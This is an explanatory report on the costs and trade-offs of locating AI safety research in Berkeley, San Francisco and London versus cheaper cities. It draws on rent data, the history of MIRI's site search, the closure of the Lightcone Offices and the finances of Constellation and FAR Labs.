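# Where to base AI safety research: the Bay Area and London compared with remote work and cheaper places

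## How safety research gathered in three expensive cities, and what they cost

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it is experimental, such as testing whether a trained model deceives its users, and some is mathematical theory or advice to governments. Universities do part of the work, as do the AI companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Small nonprofits and independent researchers who live on grants do much of the rest.

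A large share of these people work in Berkeley, San Francisco or London. Each is a hub, meaning a city where many safety researchers, their organisations and their funders are within easy reach of one another. A one-bedroom flat in San Francisco now rents for over a thousand dollars a month more than one in Berkeley, so grouping the two as "the Bay Area", as people who live elsewhere tend to do, hides a large difference in cost. But researchers in Berkeley are farther from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, roughly half an hour across the bay by train.

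All three cities are among the most expensive places in the world to rent a home. The location premium is the extra yearly cost of employing and housing the same researcher in a hub instead of a cheaper place, and most of it is housing.

### How the hubs arose

Nobody planned the Bay Area hub. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved there in February 2005. It was a small nonprofit that worried about superhuman AI long before the subject was respectable. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Both dates come from a community wiki on LessWrong, an online forum where much early thinking about AI risk appeared. GiveWell does no safety research, but Coefficient Giving, now the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, began as a GiveWell project, so the funding ended up in the same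 region as the researchers. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and a group of its former staff founded Anthropic there in 2021.

Organisations have also left the Bay Area. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit, moved there in 2016 and returned to the UK in 2019.

People in this community have argued since about 2016 over whether newcomers should follow. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, reported in 2017 that having moved to the region because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had risen. This is weak evidence, because CFAR was assessing its own effect, and the people willing to move after a workshop were probably the most committed to begin with. A better argument, also recorded on the LessWrong wiki, is that in-person conversation was far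 ahead of the public blogs, so readers in other countries were working from an old version of the field's ideas.

Some residents, however, complained that newcomers came for a community and found a lot of lonely people competing for the time of a few well-connected ones. Newcomers pay full rent from the first month, but the introductions that were supposed to justify it may come a year later or never.

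London's hub formed around an AI company and a public body, while the Bay Area's began with nonprofits and a funder. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and stayed there after Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 the British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which has a large technical staff and tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. London also draws academic researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, which are each about an hour away by train.

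### What a safety nonprofit pays for

Salaries are the largest expense at almost any research nonprofit, counting payroll taxes, pensions and health insurance. Computing, office space and travel come next, in proportions that vary greatly with the kind of research.

The price of computing hardly depends on location. Researchers who experiment on models rent specialised chips by the hour or pay an AI company for access to its models, and the supplier charges a team in Berkeley the same rate as a team in Blackpool. Local prices therefore affect only half the budget of an organisation that spends the other half on computing, but nearly all the budget of one that employs theorists with laptops.

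Travel, unlike rent, costs less in a hub. Staff there can walk to meetings that everyone else has to fly to. An organisation without a central office usually has to bring its people together a few times a year, and the hotels and airfares use up some of what it saves on rent.

Location affects a safety nonprofit's budget through office rent and through salaries, which depend on employees' rents and the offers they could get from other employers nearby. Because salaries are a much larger expense than office rent, housing costs affect the budget more than office rent does.

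### The price of a home

Zumper's *National Rent Report*, a monthly survey by a rental listings company, covers 100 American cities on a single measure, the median asking rent. Oakland, which borders Berkeley to the south, is in it. Its figures for May 2026 allow a direct comparison between the Bay Area and three cheaper cities with strong universities:

| City | One-bedroom, per month | Change in a year | One-bedroom, per year | Half of a two-bedroom, per month |
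|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,000 | +21.2% | $48,000 | $2,750 |
| Oakland | $2,050 | +6.2% | $24,600 | $1,300 |
| Philadelphia | $1,490 | −3.2% | $17,880 | $875 |
| Austin | $1,420 | −5.3% | $17,040 | $930 |
| Pittsburgh | $1,350 | +3.8% | $16,200 | $805 |

San Francisco's median one-bedroom rent reached $4,000 for the first time in May. A researcher living alone there paid $31,800 a year more in rent than one in Pittsburgh. Sharing a two-bedroom flat reduces the difference to about $23,000, which is still a lot on a grant or a fellowship stipend.

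The gap is also widening quickly. Zumper's growth rates imply that a one-bedroom in San Francisco cost about $1,800 a month more than one in Austin in May 2025. A year later the difference was $2,580. San Francisco rents kept rising after that. In *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*, a report for the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, Wang (2026) gives Zumper's November figures as $4,410 for a one-bedroom, up 26% in a year, and $6,620 for a two-bedroom, up 28%. The two-bedroom figure was the highest in the country, more than $1,000 above New York's.

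These numbers come from a listings company, so they cover only what landlords advertise. SFist's *Average Rent for San Francisco One Bedroom Apartment Hits $4,000* (2026) warns that Zumper's data come mainly from newer and larger buildings and tend to leave out flats in small or old ones. Many San Franciscans pay less than the median suggests.

A second measure is meant to correct for this. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) starts from the Census Bureau's median rents and updates them by following the rents of the same flats over time. The June report put a San Francisco one-bedroom at $3,478 a month, 13% below Zumper's May figure, and found that rents across the city had risen 16.9% in a year. But Apartment List's national figure for a one-bedroom is also lower, at $1,211 against Zumper's $1,519, so the premium over the national median is similar, at about $27,000 a year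 using Apartment List's figures and about $30,000 using Zumper's.

Meanwhile, rents in most of the country have barely moved. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* for December 2026 puts the national median rent at $1,375, up half a percent from a year earlier.

#### Berkeley

Berkeley is missing from Zumper's table, but landlords there must report the starting rent of new tenancies to the city's official register. Williams and Eberhart (2026), in *Market Medians*, a memorandum to the city's rent board, give the median starting rent in 2025 as $2,280 a month for a one-bedroom and $1,895 for a studio. These are rents that tenants agreed to pay, so they are better evidence than asking prices, though older. In the last quarter of the year the one-bedroom median was $2,650, based on a small number of lettings (316 of all sizes, out of 3,991 in the year). The Berkeley Rent Board's *Data & Reports*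 page now carries a notice that some figures in the 2025 report are under review for possible discrepancies.

RentCafe's *Berkeley, CA Rental Market Trends* (2026) gives an average of $2,873 for a one-bedroom in May 2026. This figure is more comparable to Zumper's than the official one is, because RentCafe is also a listings company, though it reports an average and Zumper a median. With the official $2,280 as the low end and RentCafe's $2,873 as the high end, a year in a Berkeley one-bedroom costs between $11,000 and $18,000 more than a year in Pittsburgh, which is between a third and three-fifths of the premium for San Francisco. Anyone arguing that "the Bay Area" is too expensive for safety research has to specify whether they mean San Francisco or Berkeley.

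Berkeley's rents have also been flat for years. Under the city's rent control, a landlord can charge the market rent when a flat falls vacant but can then raise it only a little each year. The median rent ceiling for tenants who took a one-bedroom between 2016 and 2020 is now $2,240, within 2% of what newcomers paid in 2025. For those who arrived between 1999 and 2005, it is $1,336. So a researcher who came with the first wave may still live cheaply, but someone who came in 2018 pays almost as much as someone who came last year. The LessWrong wiki quotes an old, undated advertisement for a three-bedroom house on Ward Street, then home to a cluster of community households, at $4,100 a month. The median rent for a new three-bedroom tenancy in Berkeley in 2025 was $4,095.

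#### London

London is harder to compare. Zumper's table covers only American cities, and Britain's official rent index averages existing tenancies with new ones, which makes a city look cheaper than it is for a new arrival. London tenants also generally pay council tax, a local tax on the home, on top of the rent, while American landlords pay property tax and recover it through the rent. Comparing a British average with Zumper's $4,000 would therefore make London look too cheap. London's rents are high by British standards, which is the comparison that matters to an organisation choosing between London and another British town.

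### San Francisco's rent emergency

On 10 September 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, declared a "rent emergency". His office's announcement, *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*, reports that the city's median rent rose 25.6% in a year, the fastest rise of any major American city in 2026. In June only 2.2% of flats in the city's apartment buildings were vacant and available, compared with 4.5% in Oakland and 6.5% in Chicago. In 2024 the city authorised fewer new homes than in any year since 2010.

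Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, attributes the surge to the AI boom and reports predictions that it will get worse once the big AI companies go public and hundreds of their employees become multimillionaires. Zumper also lists AI hiring as a cause, along with scarce housing and the return of workers to downtown offices. Employees of safety nonprofits therefore have to bid for flats against the staff of the same companies whose presence makes San Francisco worth considering. SFist reports that the highest rents in the city in May were in SoMa and South Beach, the area where Anthropic has its headquarters.

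Tenants describe their rents in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie declares 'rent emergency' amid rising costs* (2026). One woman and her roommate pay $5,000 a month between them. A man pays $4,800 for a rent-controlled two-bedroom in Pacific Heights and says friends who are renting now pay $6,000 or $7,000 in Mission Bay, where OpenAI is located.

The mayor's package will do little for a researcher who has yet to arrive, because it protects people who already have a lease. It pays for more lawyers for tenants facing eviction and raises compensation for some of those who lose their homes. It also caps the rent increases that landlords of rent-controlled flats have saved up from earlier years at 10% a year. Lurie signed laws on legal counsel and sudden rent rises on 19 November (San Francisco Office of the Mayor, *News from the Office of the Mayor*, 2026). Mission Local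 likewise observed that the September proposals were meant more to stabilise current tenants than to make the city affordable to future ones. A safety organisation's newest hires, and fellows who come for a few months on a funded research placement, pay market rent when they move in.

### The price of a desk

American landlords usually quote office rents in dollars per square foot per year, and London agents do the same in pounds. The yearly cost of a desk is that figure multiplied by the space each person takes up. At 150 square feet per person, a reasonable allowance including meeting rooms and a kitchen, each extra $10 per square foot adds $1,500 a year per desk. An office at $80 a square foot would therefore cost $4,500 a year more per person than one at $50.

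That is a significant expense for a small organisation, but it is much smaller than the gap in home rents. A San Francisco flat rents for $31,800 more than a Pittsburgh one. Office rent would have to be $212 a square foot higher to add as much, which is more than the total rent for ordinary office space in any of the three hubs.

Office and home rents need not move together, either. Downtown San Francisco's offices sat half-empty for years after the pandemic and have filled up again only recently, so for a time an organisation could find space in the city more easily than its staff could find homes. Several safety organisations and independent researchers now split the cost of space in shared offices, which usually provide meals and events as well as desks and have their own budgets.

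### Who pays the difference

An employer with staff in several places has to decide whether to pay the same salary for the same job everywhere or to make a cost-of-living adjustment, which varies the salary by where the employee lives. This decision determines who pays the location premium.

Suppose a nonprofit wants a researcher in San Francisco to be as well off, after rent, as a colleague in Pittsburgh. The rent difference is $31,800 a year, but tenants pay rent out of taxed income. If taxes take 40 cents of each extra dollar, which is about right for a Californian salary in the low six figures, the employer has to add $53,000 to the gross salary. For Berkeley, the employer would have to add between $19,000 and $30,000.

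Paying everyone the same salary does not remove the premium. If the organisation sets a salary that is comfortable in Pittsburgh, its San Francisco staff cover the $31,800 themselves, and in time those with children or without savings will leave. If it sets a San Francisco salary, it pays the premium for every employee, including those who live far from the city. Many employers compromise with two or three regional pay bands, or an adjustment that covers half the difference.

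Higher costs shorten an organisation's runway, the time it can operate on the money it already has. Ten people who cost $200,000 each a year can work for 18 months on $3 million. With the full San Francisco adjustment, the same money lasts 14 months.

Rent is only one basis for such an adjustment, and it is too narrow for a family. United Way Bay Area, a charity, estimates that two adults with two children need $164,000 a year for basic needs in San Francisco, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Other employers ignore living costs and match what local competitors pay for the same skills. A safety nonprofit in San Francisco competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay experienced researchers far more than most charities could, and adjusting pay for rent would not close that gap. Moving to Pittsburgh would not entirely close it either, since a good researcher there can still take a job in San Francisco.

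## Second thoughts about Berkeley: the search for another site and the closing of the Lightcone Offices

People who run safety institutions in Berkeley know how expensive it is, and some have seriously considered leaving. In 2020 and 2021, MIRI looked for a new site elsewhere in North America. Two years later, the founders of the Lightcone Offices, then a busy shared office, closed it for reasons that had little to do with rent.

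### The search for another site

Much of the argument took place among the rationalists, the loose community around LessWrong, whose members care about reasoning well and in many cases about AI risk. In the autumn of 2020, a MIRI employee who posts as mingyuan wrote in *The rationalist community's location problem* that people had complained about Berkeley ever since the first rationalists settled there, but had never agreed on where to go instead (mingyuan, 2020). Suggestions included New York, Oxford, Prague, a castle, a private island and the places the speakers came from.

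mingyuan had always brushed these ideas aside, because several hundred people with jobs, leases and friends in Berkeley would have had to agree on one destination. The pandemic made a move more realistic. Work had gone remote, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and most of the group houses mingyuan knew had already dissolved or moved.

Most of the criteria were practical. Members needed the right to live in the new place, which favoured staying in the United States, and had to be able to get by in English. Rents had to be lower than Berkeley's to make moving worthwhile. Many American towns forbid unrelated adults to share a home, which would rule out group houses. People also wanted to visit each other on foot. A few of them drove to Moraga, a quiet suburb near Berkeley, and found small houses about five times as far apart, no pavements and no natural place to meet.

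One reply proposed a pledge to move everybody at once, though it was never put into effect. It was modelled on the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians promised to move to New Hampshire once that many people had signed. Under such a pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, signers don't have to move unless enough others sign too, so nobody has to fear being the only one who goes. The commenter suggested asking MIRI and other organisations whether they would come, then having the rationalists vote on a site, and then setting a threshold of perhaps 50 signatures. The commenter added that they were probably too attached to their own group house to take part themselves.

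MIRI's own search went much further. Its staff spent hundreds of hours on it and cut a long list of places to about 30. They wanted a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, within driving distance of a city, where researchers could think clearly and take long walks. By May 2021 they had two favourites. One was near Bellingham, Washington, a town of 90,000 close to the Canadian border, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. They also liked southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno, but had not found a suitable property in any of them.

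Some people worried that either town would make recruitment harder. The commenter abergal, speaking personally and not for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, warned that the distance from major cities would seriously hamper MIRI's ability to hire good people, arguably its most important task. Couples would be especially hard to attract, because researchers' partners usually need work too and small towns have few jobs.

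In June 2021 MIRI decided to stay in Berkeley, mainly because it had become less sure of its research strategy. It did not want to pay the large one-off cost of moving based on a guess about what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and its winters too dark, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. MIRI still expected some of its staff to start living and working elsewhere.

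### Why nobody leaves first

mingyuan had come down on the side of staying months earlier, despite disliking the Bay Area more than most of its rationalists do and preferring Oxford. What settled it was how few people would follow. mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might go with MIRI to rural New Hampshire. By mingyuan's estimate the Bay Area community had at least 400 people before the pandemic.

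Some rough arithmetic shows why they stay. Suppose each of those 400 people values having the others nearby at $20,000 a year. A one-bedroom flat in Berkeley costs between $11,000 and $18,000 a year more than one in Pittsburgh. Anyone who moved to Pittsburgh alone would save at most $18,000 and lose $20,000, so each is right to stay. If all 400 moved together, they would keep each other's company and save between $4.4 million and $7.2 million a year in rent. The $20,000 is invented, but any figure above the rent saving gives the same result.

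The arithmetic doesn't count what a move would give up. The commenter who suggested the pledge called the Bay Area "a terrible place to live in many ways" but thought MIRI could attract a top programmer there more easily than to Phoenix, where housing cost about a fifth as much. The professors at Stanford and Berkeley would also stay where they were.

The question came up again in 2022 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of safety research's money and staff. One member proposed shifting the movement's American centre to the East Coast. The member counted ten universities in the world's top 100 between Boston and Washington and only two in the Bay Area, and added that the East Coast has shorter flights to Europe and that living costs are lower in Boston and Washington. But the member proposed that people working on AI stay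 in the Bay Area.

Even readers who liked the East Coast objected. One who lived near Boston conceded that the movement had gathered in Berkeley largely by historical accident, but called the city a Schelling point, a place people choose because they expect others to choose it. Student organisers had spent that summer in Berkeley because other student organisers would be there. A new organisation in Boston would be farther from the densest cluster of other organisations and funders. Moving the large ones together would take weeks or months of their entire staff's time. Boston, New York and Washington also don't form a single hub, since people living in different ones cannot easily meet every week.

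A former MIRI employee argued in 2020 that a community gets more work done when everyone is in one city, but recruits better when it has members near every major university. The revival of LessWrong, which had fallen quiet by the mid-2010s, supports both claims. The former employee laid the groundwork for it while living in Austin and flying in for gatherings, and later moved to the Bay Area. Oliver Habryka decided to take the project on around the time of a New Year's party they both attended after that move. Habryka thinks it very unlikely that he would have started without knowing the former employee socially.

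The same former employee thought that a hub could still empty gradually, without a pledge, if there were already smaller hubs for organisations to move to. 80,000 Hours had moved back to Britain in this way and seemed to be doing well.

### What the Lightcone Offices cost

Habryka now runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In August 2021, two months after MIRI chose to stay, Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley that gave its members free desks and food. Lightcone says the format heavily influenced Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley.

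Habryka and Pace (2023) give the running costs in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. About 100 people had more or less permanent access, and the last column divides the cost by that number.

| | Per month | Per year | Per member, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 | $8,400 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 | $4,200 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 | $600 |
| Lightcone's staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 | $750 |
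| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 | $13,950 |

Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, but that number includes guests and people who came to parties, so it is little help in estimating the price of a desk.

The full cost was higher, at about $3 million, according to the founders in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. For five or six months they rented two floors, at about $140,000 a month. They also spent roughly $136,000 on furniture, about half of which they expected to reuse. The offices were open for 20 months, so the total works out to $1.8 million a year, or $18,000 a year per member if there were 100 members throughout.

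Some of this cost came from renting from WeWork, which let Lightcone open within three weeks and gave it the option to leave at short notice. The founders reckon that they paid about one and a half times what they needed to. At a normal rent, the yearly running costs in the table would have been $280,000 lower. The cost per member would have been about $11,000, roughly the extra rent that a member now pays to live in Berkeley instead of Pittsburgh.

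A critic argued that the money would have bought more research in Europe. If 30 full-time researchers would have lost a third of their output without the offices, the offices were worth the work of ten people. The critic claimed that the same money could have covered pay, housing and desks for 50. That claim used a cost of $185,000 a month, which wrongly counts the yearly bill for staff time every month. The correct figure is $116,250, which would have supported 31 people at the critic's rate of $3,700 a person per month.

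That is still three times the offices' estimated value of ten people, but the estimate depends on the guess that 30 researchers worked there full time. If all 100 members worked there full time and gained as much, the offices were worth 33 people, and the two options were about equal. Ben Pace, who managed the offices with Habryka, raised a different objection. He replied that people will always take free money and nominally try to please the donor, but getting them to do specific and difficult work is much harder.

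### Why the founders closed them

Cost was hardly a factor in the decision to close the offices. Pace believed that Open Philanthropy considered them worth the money and would have kept paying for them.

Habryka closed the offices mainly because he had lost trust in the community they served. He had justified the spending by assuming that effective altruists and AI safety researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them do more of the same was valuable. He already doubted this when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist whose foundation had helped fund Lightcone.

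Habryka thought people in the movement were often ready to justify dishonest or aggressive plans by the good those plans were supposed to do, and he saw FTX as an extreme case. He also suspected that people worried about AI had sped up its development, since they had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an office that helped almost everyone in this community might be doing harm.

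The rules for admission added to his unease. The founders invited people whose work they respected, but also people in good standing with the movement, such as those with grants from its big funders. They turned away people whom others would find very unpleasant to work beside. Pace wrote that over the last year he had chosen people mainly for their good standing, and that this increasingly let in people who, as far as he knew, had done no great work. Under strong social pressure, Habryka had kept out interesting people who were slightly awkward, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake.

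One reader asked why they had not made better choices about whom to support. Pace answered that they had set out to support the effective altruism community and could not decide by themselves who belonged to it.

Pace also thought that few new projects had come out of the offices, even though 100 people with similar interests ate lunch together there, except between people who already had a long history. He saw little common spirit in general, but named some exceptions, including a series of maths talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI its values. This was his impression, and he had not counted projects, but he had spent a year and a half trying to make the offices work, so he had no obvious motive to understate their results.

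He also had practical complaints. He needed to spend at least a fifth of each week in a space to understand how it was working, and by then Lightcone was also renovating a second site. An office is also hard to experiment with, because its members mostly want a desk and to be left alone.

Before the offices closed, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several benefits he had been unaware of, though he did not list them, and became more hopeful about building such places in future.

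One user of the offices, a participant in the MATS fellowship, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, wrote in reply to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that talking to so many researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning. The comparison was with a place where nobody else worked on the subject, and beginners have the most to gain from being near experts, so the figure is weak evidence of how much an experienced researcher would gain. Another commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised the money for a new office from the same funders within a few weeks. If that is right, the people who used the offices wanted another one.

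### Groupthink and inner circles

Many researchers had told Habryka they thought better after leaving Berkeley, or after getting some distance from the core of its community, a criticism that could apply to any hub. Several people he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away altogether. He did not know whether evidence would confirm that researchers who distanced themselves produced more.

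When a reader asked what the mechanism might be, Habryka blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and an unclear ranking, in which people feel they must hold certain views and display "good judgement" to operate in Berkeley. After FTX collapsed, less money was available and seeming unreasonable became riskier.

Shared offices may have made this worse, since everyone can see who has a keycard. Even Habryka, who ran one of them, worried about being left out of some inner circle after the Lightcone Offices and Constellation had opened. This criticism is awkward for defenders of hubs, because people pay Berkeley rents to be close to colleagues and funders, and that closeness creates the pressure to conform.

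But the evidence for it is thin, because it consists of what people told Habryka, and someone who left and lost touch with the field is less likely to have told him so. He also distrusted his own motives. He noted that people who feel alienated as their social world becomes more professional often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old one.

Other researchers disputed how bad things were. Habryka thought a substantial fraction of the people working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. One commenter put the share at 10% to 20%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a good part of his own work had this purpose and defended it as worth doing, but he called it "pretty wild" to describe all of DeepMind's safety work that way.

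Moving is also unlikely to help. The Boston reader who had objected to the East Coast plan found social life in Boston looser than in the Bay Area, which had a clear pyramid with access to the best workspaces at the top. But the reader thought this was because Boston was a smaller hub, and expected a pyramid to form there too if it grew as large. On that view, several medium-sized hubs would be healthier than one big one, wherever it was.

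Choosing members for the quality of their thinking also has risks. One commenter, who had worked at the Lightcone Offices almost from the start, advised future offices to select people who want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who want to reduce the risk from AI. Another strongly disagreed, saying this would lock in one approach to the research.

### Lighthaven

Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel that it had bought. Instead it turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences, workshops and training programmes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to safety work, lent $16.5 million for the purchase and about $3.3 million more for building work. Water damage and mould were much worse than Lightcone had expected, and the renovation cost between $7 million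 and $8 million, bringing the total to roughly $24 million. Lightcone thinks the property might fetch $20 million as a conference venue, but perhaps only $15 million from a hotelier who would throw away most of the improvements.

Lighthaven charges for most of what it provides. Lightcone says that free desks had created strange incentives and a good deal of sycophancy, and that paying customers have less reason to flatter their host. It accepts that charging will prevent some worthwhile events. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, have a permanent place there. The arrangement is close to what Pace wanted when he announced the closure, which was something like a continuing festival for different audiences, perhaps with a small office attached. He has since said that Lightcone never stopped believing in meeting in person, but came to regret the community it had first invested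 in.

A venue open to paying customers will sometimes host people its donors oppose. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, by a former donor, argues that people donated to keep Lighthaven going because they believed it served humanity's long-term future. It contends that they would not have given if they had seen it as a business that serves anyone who pays, including people working against that goal.

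Charging has made Lighthaven nearly self-supporting. In its first year it covered 70% of its costs while about 45% full, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. In 2025 it took in about $3.2 million, or 89% of the $3.6 million it spent. Without the $1 million of interest on Tallinn's loan, it would have made a surplus of $600,000, so donors are paying for Berkeley property. A similar inn near Bellingham would have roughly halved the interest and turned the loss into a small profit, if hotels there are cheaper by the same proportion as homes and the same customers had been willing to go.

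Lightcone's other projects, chiefly LessWrong, bring in little income and used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Coefficient Giving no longer funds Lightcone, although its staff have praised LessWrong's effect on the field. Lightcone therefore depends on private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. Lightcone warned that if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, it would probably shut down and begin selling Lighthaven. By June 2026, the donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, against a goal of $2 million.

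## Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley

FAR, a research nonprofit now called FAR.AI, was one of the three organisations based at the Lightcone Offices. In March 2023, as those offices were closing, it opened its own office in downtown Berkeley, called FAR Labs. Constellation, a larger shared office that is also downtown, began as a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to subvert their users.

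Constellation has relied on donors from the beginning, while FAR Labs initially hoped to fund itself through members' dues. Their tax filings look much more alike than this difference suggests.

### Who gets in

Constellation has grown fast. In April 2025 it had five floors and over 100 people a week, according to *Site Operations Lead*, its advertisement for a manager. It now has seven floors and more than 25 organisations, and *Astra Fellowship*, which sets out the terms of its main training programme, mentions more than 300 weekly visitors. That number probably includes people who come for a talk or a meal. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* describes a community of "over 100 researchers", which is likely to be closer to the number who work there regularly.

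Constellation offers continuing access to "select individuals and teams" working on AI safety. Most other people come in through one of its programmes:

| Programme | Length | Whom it is for | What Constellation provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | 3–6 months | People already working full time on AI safety | Desk, meals, housing and travel, but no stipend |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | People moving into safety work or into a bigger role in it | Desk, meals, a mentor and $8,400 a month |
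| Founders Residency | 6 months | Founders who have settled on a plan | Up to four desks, advice and introductions, but no money |

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is aimed at people who live outside the Bay Area and have spent little time in its office. In May 2025, Constellation said the ideal candidate already had funding and either had a mentor or could work without one. Fellows continue their own research and come in at least three days a week. They can stay for up to six months in any two-year period.

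Astra is closer to a training post. Fellows who run experiments on AI models also get about $15,000 a month for computing, so each of them costs $42,000 in stipend and about $75,000 in computing over five months, excluding staff and desks. The first fellows, in early 2024, received free housing and $15,000 for ten weeks, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*. Housing is not on the current list of benefits, and a one-bedroom flat in Berkeley would take 27% to 34% of the stipend.

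Moving Astra to a cheaper city would save little. Over five months, a one-bedroom in Berkeley costs $4,600 to $7,500 more than one in Pittsburgh, which is 4% to 6% of the $117,000. For a fellow who works on strategy and needs no computing budget, the difference is 11% to 18% of the stipend.

The Founders Residency is the current form of Constellation's incubator. It takes three to six teams at a time, charges no fee and takes no equity. The next residency runs from January to July 2027, after which most teams are expected to find their own space. Constellation used to describe the incubator as a source of funding too. It now expects most teams to have raised money already, and offers to introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

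FAR Labs is smaller and simpler than Constellation. It had about 30 members six months after it opened, most of them from four organisations, and was aiming for 40 to 50. By autumn 2025 it had over 40, according to *Co-working Space Manager*, a job advertisement from FAR.AI. Individuals and organisations can both apply, but in 2023 FAR Labs gave organisations priority. Members get a desk, lunch and dinner every day, and regular seminars.

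### Who pays

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3 million for Constellation's office. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, people from about 20 organisations were working there, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* records a later grant of $3.2 million for general support. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists a June 2024 grant of $16.75 million for programmes and running costs. The three grants total almost $23 million.

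American charities also have to publish a yearly tax return, Form 990. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* summarises Constellation's return for 2023, its first as a separate organisation. Constellation had 13 employees and spent $2,812,000. It earned $1,062,306 from its services, which covered 38% of its spending. Most of those earnings presumably came from resident organisations paying for their space.

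The return probably covers only part of the year, because Constellation still belonged to Redwood in June 2023. Redwood later transferred $4.3 million in grant money and other assets to the new organisation. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* shows that the two best-paid executives received between a third and a half as much in 2023 as in 2024, which also suggests a partial year. If the return covers six months, Constellation was spending about $5.6 million a year. It can't have spent much of that on fellows, because the first ones arrived in 2024.

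Nobody has published a count of Constellation's users in 2023. If it had 100 a week, as in early 2025, the cost was about $56,000 a year per weekly user, or $28,000 if the return covers a full year. The true figure could be lower, because some of the spending must have been one-off setup costs.

Constellation's income rose to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data. Its assets grew by more than that, so its liabilities must have grown too, and we can't tell from these totals how much it spent. Constellation now lists 33 staff, including an executive chef. At a guessed average of $150,000 each, including taxes and benefits, payroll alone would be about $5 million a year.

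There are better figures for FAR Labs. FAR.AI's 2024 tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, lists the office's cost separately, at $1,142,509, and gives its membership as 40 to 50. That is $22,900 to $28,600 a year per member, compared with about $18,000 at the Lightcone Offices. To cover the full cost, each member would have to pay $1,900 to $2,400 a month, roughly the rent of a one-bedroom flat in Berkeley.

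They evidently pay much less. FAR.AI earned $429,091 in 2024 from all its activities, including any consulting, so dues cannot have covered more than 38% of the cost of the office. This is the same share as at Constellation, the office that is supposed to depend on donors. *Programs*, FAR.AI's description of its services, describes longer memberships as "priced to cover operational costs" but gives no price.

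There are two reasons not to call this a failure. FAR Labs always intended grants to pay for its visitors, workshops and programmes, and the $1.1 million includes a weekly seminar and a scheme for new organisations. FAR.AI's own employees also work there, and FAR.AI can't count payments to itself as income. If its employees made up a third of the members, dues from the other members could have covered up to 56% of those members' share of the costs. Even that would leave a much larger loss than the slight one FAR Labs said it was running at in 2023.

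Dues don't make an office independent of donors, because most of the organisations that might rent a desk live on grants themselves, often from Coefficient Giving. But dues do change who decides whether the office is worth having. A nonprofit that has to pay $2,000 a month for each desk will consider renting a cheaper office and hiring another employee instead. If it stays, it presumably thinks the office is worth at least that much. At a heavily subsidised office, the funder has to make this judgement for everyone, and at Constellation some of the funder's staff benefited from the office's perks, such as its lunches.

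Full-cost dues would exclude the people with the least money, such as independent researchers on small grants. A donor can pay for their desks, or give them the money and let them decide whether to spend it on a desk.

### How an office is supposed to improve research

Constellation bases its argument for Berkeley on economic geography. Organisations in the same field that settle near each other form a cluster, where it is easier to find staff and investors. People in a cluster also pick up tacit knowledge, which others have learned from experience and rarely write down. Each new arrival makes the place more useful to the next. Constellation's example is Silicon Valley, which shows that a cluster can be enormously productive but not that any particular office will be.

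In 2025, Constellation described how collaborations are meant to start at lunch. Someone talks about their work, someone at the same table has an idea or offers to help, and they soon start working together. This is one reason both offices spend so much on food. In 2024, FAR.AI spent $433,422 on meals and catering, including for events, compared with $517,275 on premises.

On its donation page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*, Constellation reports that many researchers say their work improved or changed direction because of people they worked with there. It doesn't say how many, or what they would have done otherwise. Lightcone also fed about 100 people a day, but its founders saw few new projects result, so meals alone are not enough.

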